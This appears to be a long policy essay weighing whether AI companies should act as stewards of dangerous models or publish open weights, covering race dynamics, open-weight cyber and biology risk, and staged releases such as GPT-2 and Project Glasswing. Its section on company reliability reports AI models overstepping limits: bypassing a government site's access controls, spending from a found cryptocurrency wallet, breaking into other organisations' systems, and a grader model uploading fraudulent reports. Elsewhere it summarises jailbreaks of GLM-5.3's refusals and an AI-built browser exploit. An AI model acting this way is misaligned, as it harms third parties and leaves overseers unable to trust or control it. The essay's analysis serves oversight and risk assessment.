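"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes remedies that don't clearly favour a few companies. One deliberately arbitrary rule lets the tallest person able to act decide for everyone. This removes the risk created by many people deciding separately, but it offers no protection against the tallest person's own mistakes. A majority vote does better. If five developers each have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three wrongly vote for release is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single controller. The arithmetic that makes fifty separate deciders look dangerous therefore also makes a joint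 decision look much safer than a single controller.

Scientists have made such a joint decision at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed the dangers. They lifted the moratorium after agreeing on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss whether everyone affected by a decision should have a vote, not only those able to carry it out. In AI, that would include many people outside the companies.

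One objection is that lone dissenters have done much good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that acting alone usually turns out well. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Both answers are plausible, but neither shows how to weigh many useful acts of defiance against one very harmful release.

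### Room to slow down

Bostrom illustrates the value of a lead with a developer that has finished a very advanced AI system except for its control mechanism, which needs six more months of work. With a year's lead, the developer can finish the mechanism and still be first, but with only a month's lead it must either give up first place or go ahead without the mechanism. The same problem arises if safety measures make the system a hundred times slower. More competitors near the front make it more likely that one will go ahead without the safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

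He argued that openness narrows the gap between the leading developer and its rivals, because developers who share algorithms and code differ mainly in computing power and data. By openness he meant publishing source code and research, because he was writing before the dispute over open weights. Publishing weights gives rivals a working model that they can retrain or distil, but it doesn't reveal how to train the next one, so it probably narrows the gap less than publishing the research methods would.

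Events this autumn offer some evidence that a few leaders can coordinate. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that within two days of Amodei's September call for a slowdown, the heads of rival companies had backed it. Fifty developers would be unlikely to respond so quickly. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, but these are the companies' own reports, and both companies are still competing.

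A developer's room to slow down depends on the size of its lead, and having few competitors doesn't guarantee a large one. Two evenly matched companies have no more room to pause than twenty. A safety-minded leader can also speed up the race. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and so pressures its rivals to adopt them. He concedes that this works better when the company is ahead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

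Bostrom weighs the tighter race against the benefits of openness. Openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners, though this only works if the winner can't go back on its promise to share. Outsiders who don't share a developer's hopes may also be especially useful for safety, because a developer soon finds out if its system is less capable than it hoped but can deceive itself about safety for much longer.

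Bostrom tentatively judged that almost any openness is desirable in the near term. For the long term, he thought that a closer race between developers would make AI harder to control and so increase the risk to humanity's survival. He recommended sharing safety techniques regardless, and being open about a project's goals and governance. A company that keeps its weights private can follow both recommendations, and it can hardly cite Bostrom's analysis to justify keeping its safety evidence secret.

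### The geopolitical version

The steward argument also has a version about countries, in which democracies must stay ahead. Amodei expects AI to soon resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working on military strategy, weapons research and intelligence. In his June essay, he compares a nation three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and other countries could join once they met its standards.

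Amodei most fears a model that China trains in secret, and he thinks a shortage of chips could prevent that. This argument therefore has little to do with whether weights are open.

American openness still matters somewhat. If an American company published its strongest model, the Chinese government would get it for free, along with the benefit of the computing used to train it. China would still need chips to run many copies and to train a successor. Bostrom's analysis suggests that a country with more computing power can allow some openness, because when everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computing power has the advantage. The United States could therefore restrict chip exports and allow open weights without contradiction, as long as the published models were not dangerous.

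The geopolitical argument is also in tension with the wish to slow down, because if falling behind means defeat, every month of caution is a military risk. Amodei's answer is export controls, but this depends on the controls working and on China not responding by racing harder. Democracies also don't need any particular company to hold the lead, since a government laboratory or a group of allied states could hold it. Democratic governments can misuse the technology as well. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse.

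### How reliable are the companies?

The argument depends on whether the organisations that control the models are competent, secure and well-meaning. The companies have recently published a lot of evidence about their own competence, and much of it is unfavourable.

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its AI models did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, which OpenAI marked as critical, a model got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, which OpenAI discovered in September, a model made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. The model's written reasoning mentioned the question of permission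 and then described the money as "effectively abandoned".

Some of the automated checks also failed. An AI model that graded the hospital task didn't consistently mark the behaviour as wrong, and in October another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. OpenAI says that it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It also says that it now monitors all of that traffic for such behaviour, which implies that some had gone unmonitored. This weakens the premise about monitoring, because a company that takes months to notice what its models did in its own tests may also be slow to notice what customers do with them.

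Anthropic has had similar trouble. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

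The UK's AI Security Institute saw such behaviour in a test where it had deliberately switched on internet access. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

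In Anthropic's four cases and the British test, the models ran without the public versions' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show how often customers' models misbehave. The companies also deserve credit for looking for these incidents and publishing them. A developer that never looked would have nothing to report, and there is no comparable evidence that developers of open-weight models are more careful. Still, the steward argument depends on organisations being able to control very powerful systems, and these two had difficulty containing the systems they already have.

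METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has checked Anthropic's assessment of its risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers it very unlikely that the company's models have severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did, it rates Anthropic's defences as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's case therefore depends more on its models being trustworthy than on its ability to stop them if they aren't.

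In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

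The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions didn't change. Since METR agreed that the risk was low, its review gives no reason to think that Anthropic's models were about to cause a disaster. But METR agreed because the models' abilities were limited. That is a problem for the steward argument, which is about the strongest models, because this kind of safety disappears as models improve.

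METR's reviews of a different danger, AI that speeds up research and development, also mix agreement with doubt. In its original review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, after Anthropic had given METR extensive access to private data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic admits to lapses in care in its August report, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

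Evidence of how well companies protect model weights from theft is harder to find. The incidents show what models did when they reached the internet, which is only indirect evidence of how well the companies guard their files. Good intentions are even harder to check from outside, and they would have to survive commercial pressure and changes of management and ownership. Karpf notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. An organisation that starts out well-meaning could also come to abuse its position.

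### Why these companies?

If the first five premises hold, they support giving control of the most dangerous models to someone careful, but not to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic in particular. These companies are candidates because they built the models first, which is good evidence that they are skilled at building models but not that they are cautious. In a close race, being first may even be slight evidence that they are not cautious, since Bostrom argues that a developer that skips safety work gets ahead of one that does it.

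Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote in June that AI may soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and that each needs checks on its power. He counts Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, among the checks on companies. If he is right, a company that asks to be a steward should have to show outsiders that it is fit for the role, and it should be possible to remove it if it fails.

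## How much danger do open-weight models add?

Publishing a model's weights may be dangerous even if no company deserves to be a steward. The danger depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. For example, a criminal who writes a scam email with a downloaded model has misused it, but could also have written the email by hand or with a closed model.

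### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose AI model). An assessor works through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm attackers can do without open-weight models.
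3. List the existing defences and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence of added risk by comparing the model with the tools attackers already have.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found many of the studies incomplete. Some studies of biological weapons, for example, showed that a model could supply dangerous information but didn't check how easily a person could find the same information online.

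The answer at the fourth step depends heavily on the baseline. If each developer compares its new model with the open-weight models already available, the baseline moves with every release, and each release may seem to add little danger even though ten in a row add a lot. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, avoids this problem but makes nearly every new model look dangerous, even one that changes nothing because an equally strong model is already public. The moving baseline is suited to deciding on a single release, and the fixed one to setting a policy for all releases.

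### A browser attack, step by step

An experiment with GLM-5.3 this autumn provides most of what the method needs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used the model to attack recent versions of the Firefox browser.

The threat is an attacker with little skill or money who wants to read files on strangers' computers. When Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixes a security flaw, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches the browser's 200 million users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw and build a web page that exploits it. The attacker could then steal files and saved passwords from anyone who opens the page, even if they don't click on anything.

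Some of this risk existed already. Exploiting a patch gap used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model, so few attackers could do it. Firefox also defends against such attacks with weekly updates and built-in protections meant to stop a malicious page from reaching the user's files, even after it gains some control of the browser's memory. The attacker also has to get people to visit the page.

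GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. For the most recent versions, the flaw revealed by the published correction wasn't enough, and the model had to combine it with a second, unpublished flaw. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so a real attacker might spend well over $1,000 before the first success. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them.

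Only part of this added risk comes from the weights being public. The researchers paid for GLM-5.3 through hosting services, and none of these services, including Z.ai's own, refused or blocked the work. A closed model with equally weak safeguards would have been just as useful to an attacker. Open weights make the weakness permanent, because if Z.ai tightened its service, an attacker could go to another host or rent machines and run a copy. The experiment shows that the attack is now cheap, but any estimate of how many people will carry it out who couldn't have before is still a guess.

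New defences look fairly easy in this case. Software makers can keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, shorten the time between test versions and full releases, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, so the open-weight model that made the attack possible also helped to remove the flaw. These measures don't protect people who don't install updates.

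Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. They also don't treat the failure against Chrome as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. In this example, GLM-5.3 adds a real risk that software makers can reduce at moderate cost. Kapoor and colleagues considered a similar example in 2024, the automated discovery of software flaws, and judged the added risk to be low, but the models have improved a great deal since then.

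### How far behind are open-weight models?

Government testers have measured hacking ability more broadly by how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, based on the age of the closed models they can match. This lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before an ability that exists only behind a company's safeguards becomes available to anyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran two tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the leading open-weight candidates at the time, and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with over ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts per task. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take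 a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts.

The US testing centre CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 separately by downloading the weights, running the model on its own servers, and combining the model's results on several hacking benchmarks into one score (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). For GLM-5.3, the table below uses CAISI's later estimate, as summarised in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which relies on Epoch AI's own combined score.

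| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal tests | The frontier of the time | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
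| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined score | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, reported by Blanco | The US frontier | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, combined score | The closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concludes that the lag has shrunk to between 4 and 7 months, which is probably right, but the evidence is limited. The new range comes from two models, and Barry's later estimate for GLM-5.3 fits both the old range and the new one. The network test is also easier than a real attack, because nobody defends the network and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

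A model can be only a short time behind the frontier and still be much less capable. CAISI measured how far models got in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only two months before GLM-5.2 came out. Frontier models had improved sharply just after reaching the level that GLM-5.2 later matched.

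Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. But it never managed to run arbitrary code in the Chrome test, which the strongest models did for about half of the flaws.

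Some people consider restriction pointless when the lag is this short. A June column in Lawfare called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to strengthen computer security instead. AISI concludes that the lag still gives defenders a short but useful time to prepare. The two views are closer than they seem, since defenders would use that time to strengthen computer security.

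### GLM-5.3 and its safeguards

The strongest evidence of danger from an open-weight model comes from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says it built the model from the same base as GLM-5.2, that all the improvement came from further training, and that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the improvement can't have been a complete surprise. The further training more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, and anyone with enough computing power and skill could try the same on weights that are already public. Testing a model at release therefore doesn't establish the limit of what it may later be able to do.

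On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build a complete attack without human help. According to Blanco, GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits in 410 attempts on the Chrome benchmark (12%) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (14%). That difference could easily be chance. On a second benchmark, of flaws in other software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

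Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants rules that would cover open-weight models, so it benefits if people believe GLM-5.3 is dangerous. Z.ai benefits too if customers believe its model is almost as good as Anthropic's. The two companies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and outside tests matter more.

CAISI had published an assessment based on its own tests 12 days before Anthropic, and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Irregular, an AI security firm, tried the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These results and Epoch's success against Firefox support Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable.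 They don't show that it equals the best closed models, and Anthropic doesn't claim that either. By September, Anthropic had moved on from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. As Blanco notes, the simulation didn't run any code, so it measured how often the model complied, not whether an attack would have worked. Anthropic also chose the techniques and tested its own models, and the Amazon report in June showed that people can get round its safeguards too. But Epoch's researchers, who had no competing model to defend, met no refusals from GLM-5.3.

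CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 help explain why refusals accomplish so little here. The model refused most of a set of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used published tricks to get around its training. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in building exploits. Security testers and attackers ask for much the same work, and few attackers will state their purpose. A hosted service can also check who the customer is and what else the account has been doing.

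### Have attackers done the predicted harm?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in his 6 October essay "The Cyber Risk Discourse Is Broken" that the warnings about open weights had so far proved wrong. By then the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. Attacks would have increased, he wrote, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

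Events later in October cast more doubt on this argument. So many serious flaws came to light, including some in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, that people began to speak of "Black October". In a follow-up, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" might be too mild a word for a period in which the software industry has to make expensive changes to how it works. He also pointed out that an attack needs several things to go right, and a working exploit is only one of them.

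Lambert's argument works best against the most dramatic forecasts. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview would cause "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Anthropic had been more cautious, writing that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". If GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview, a quiet month is evidence against Wiblin's forecast but little evidence against Anthropic's.

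Blanco also cites Lambert's point that the public record ties most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. Anthropic has reported serious cases, including criminals' use of Claude to manage break-ins and what it called the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. Monitoring didn't stop these attackers from getting started, but the cases are on record because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines leaves no such record with Z.ai, and could direct a team of hacking agents through a break-in unobserved, as Saxe warns in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Counts of known cases therefore understate the share that involves open weights, by an amount nobody can measure.

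British officials' statements became more worrying during November. At the start of the month, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that Britain might soon face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, added that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. If the agency announced this rise only in late November, Lambert could hardly have seen it in public sources on 6 October. The two November statements may also describe different things, since attackers can use AI to exploit old flaws faster without using the new ones.

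In explaining the rise, the NCSC attributes the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to hacking frameworks, which are programs that let AI agents carry out an attack. Security testers originally built them for their own use. Attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The resellers offer illicit access to models hosted by others. The agency didn't single out open models or say how many attacks came by each route. It added that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker wouldn't already have.

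On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. The warning is further evidence that attackers use AI, but it doesn't show whether they use downloaded or hosted models, because "AI-enabled" covers both.

Resold access and open-weight models are substitutes, which complicates the fourth step of the method. If resellers disappeared, many of their customers would probably download a model, and if open-weight models had never existed, many of their users would probably buy from resellers. Each route therefore adds less harm than its share of attacks suggests. Resold access is easier to cut off because a developer can find and ban the accounts behind a reseller, though new ones will appear.

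Open-weight models are also cheaper. One full attempt at the simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 at the developer's advertised price, against an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was by far the weakest of the three at this task, but an attacker who tries simple break-ins on thousands of poorly protected companies may not need the best model. This fits the NCSC's description of familiar attacks that have become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

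### Biology

The public evidence on biological weapons is thinner, partly because nobody can responsibly test the whole process. The most careful attempt to measure the risk of a particular open-weight release is still OpenAI's retraining of the larger gpt-oss model, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. To imitate a determined and well-funded attacker, they trained the model on problems related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. To measure the hacking risk, they trained it on security puzzles.

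The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models but didn't substantially advance what was available. The method is good because it tests the model an attacker could make, not just the one the developer releases. The conclusion is less secure, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and wanted to release the model. The comparison with other open-weight models also used the moving baseline, which can make each release in a long series look harmless.

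The result also applied only to that summer's models. OpenAI has since treated its GPT-5 models as "High" in biology as a precaution, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, one of those models. Overall ability may not reflect skill in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking tests. Still, by 2026 an open-weight developer could no longer assume that its strongest model would pass the test OpenAI had set for gpt-oss.

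CAISI examined how GLM-5.2 handled sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. It also left the model's refusal training in place, so a modified copy would probably answer more.

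*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether such answers help novices in a laboratory. The 153 participants attempted tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Some participants had help from the leading AI models of mid-2025, and others had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI help finished the core tasks, against nearly 7% of those without it. The difference could be due to chance, and the group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little. These results support the view that practical skill was the main obstacle for beginners. They are weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have that skill, or about models more than a year newer.

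### Reading a record without a catastrophe

Nobody has publicly tied a catastrophe to an open-weight model. How reassuring this is depends on how often one would expect such a catastrophe if the warnings were right. Suppose that GLM-5.3 caused catastrophes at a steady average rate of *r* per month. The chance of seeing none in *t* months would be e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The weights have been public for about three months:

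| Average rate if the warnings are right | Chance of none in three months |
|---|---|
| One a month | 5% |
| One a year | 78% |
| One every ten years | 98% |

The record so far is therefore good evidence that criminals would not use such a model to cause a disaster within weeks. But it is barely evidence about whether GLM-5.3 will cause a catastrophe every year or never cause one, and a catastrophe every year would be a very strong reason not to publish the weights. The calculation also makes the record look more reassuring than it is. It assumes a constant rate of disasters, although real attackers need time to learn a new tool and plan, and it assumes that someone would recognise the model's part in a disaster.

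By the same reasoning, a forecast of one disaster a year would become hard to defend if many years passed without one while stronger and stronger models became public. People who make such a forecast should say in advance how long they would need to wait before changing their minds. The wait would be longer for biological attacks, because they take more preparation and fewer are expected.

Two AI models have now solved the hardest hacking test that AISI has built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, models that anyone can download will be able to do the same by about the middle of 2027, and three months of experience with GLM-5.3 will be a poor guide to how attackers use them.

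## What happened when developers held models back?

Open-weight models now trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so holding back a new model gives defenders only a limited head start. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how defenders use the time and who has to manage without the model. Most of the evidence comes from four cases.

| Model | Who restricted it | What most people couldn't get | How long |
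|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | The weights of the larger versions | February to November 2019, in stages |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Any access | From 7 April 2026, though Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Any access | 12 to 30 June 2026, with an exception for some Mythos 5 users from 26 June |
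| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | The weights | About two weeks in August 2026 |

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2, its text-writing model, for disinformation and spam, so it released the model in stages. It published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February 2019 and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet published a model as large as the biggest version, partly because other developers who could have done so were also holding back. Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2, and the Allen Institute for AI released its own model, Grover, in stages.

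OpenAI and its partners studied GPT-2 while the largest version was held back. In a Cornell survey, readers rated that version's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72), which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but didn't consider this accurate enough to rely on alone. When OpenAI released the largest version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

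That finding doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse. The model was more likely too weak to do much harm. The second-largest version was almost as convincing and had been public for three months, so if GPT-2 had been very useful to propagandists, some sign would probably have appeared. The delay also had little downside, since it mainly kept researchers outside the partnerships waiting. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the delay as a precedent for handling more dangerous research.

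### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations would meanwhile use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software.

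The announcement names 11 partners besides Anthropic. Most are large technology or security companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and the others include the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it chose the partners because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target, but it didn't describe how it decided between candidates. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate programme. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations after working with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic made membership conditional on meeting its requirements.

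Giving large software makers access was sensible because a fix to Windows or Chrome protects people who never had access to the model. It did less for smaller software makers, who had to secure their products with weaker tools. Anthropic covered much of the initial cost, with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Willison (2026), an outside observer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

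By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is more informative than the 10,000 total because it counts fixes. Outsiders can't check how many of the other flaws the partners have repaired, since many companies patch their products without announcing each flaw.

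### Finding flaws and fixing them

A newly found flaw remains dangerous until the software's maintainers fix it and users install the fix. Attackers who get a comparable model before then can find the same flaw. Outsiders can follow part of this process for open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models find in it.

Claude first lists possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends many reports directly, without this check. The maintainers decide whether the flaw is real and write a patch. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws. It had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629.

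VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, counted fewer fixes. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Garrity found another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the combined total was marked as fixed.

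| Count | Date | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high and critical severity only | 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic, all severities | 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, all severities | 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| VulnCheck, from the ledger's status labels | 2 November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

These counts cannot be combined with the 10,000 serious flaws that partners found in their own software, because the ledger covers flaws of every severity in open-source projects.

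The 4% figure probably makes the programme look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the 217 were only the entries labelled "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard's 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. Many maintainers had also probably had less than the customary 90 days to respond, because VulnCheck's figures imply that more than half of the ledger's entries, excluding duplicates and withdrawals, were added after 8 September. Finally, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without an outside firm's check and may include false alarms, which would never lead to a patch.

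Repair is slow even by Anthropic's count. The dashboard listed 97 patches in May, a figure preserved on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list. By November it listed 629, an increase of about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open in November, though they will reject some of them.

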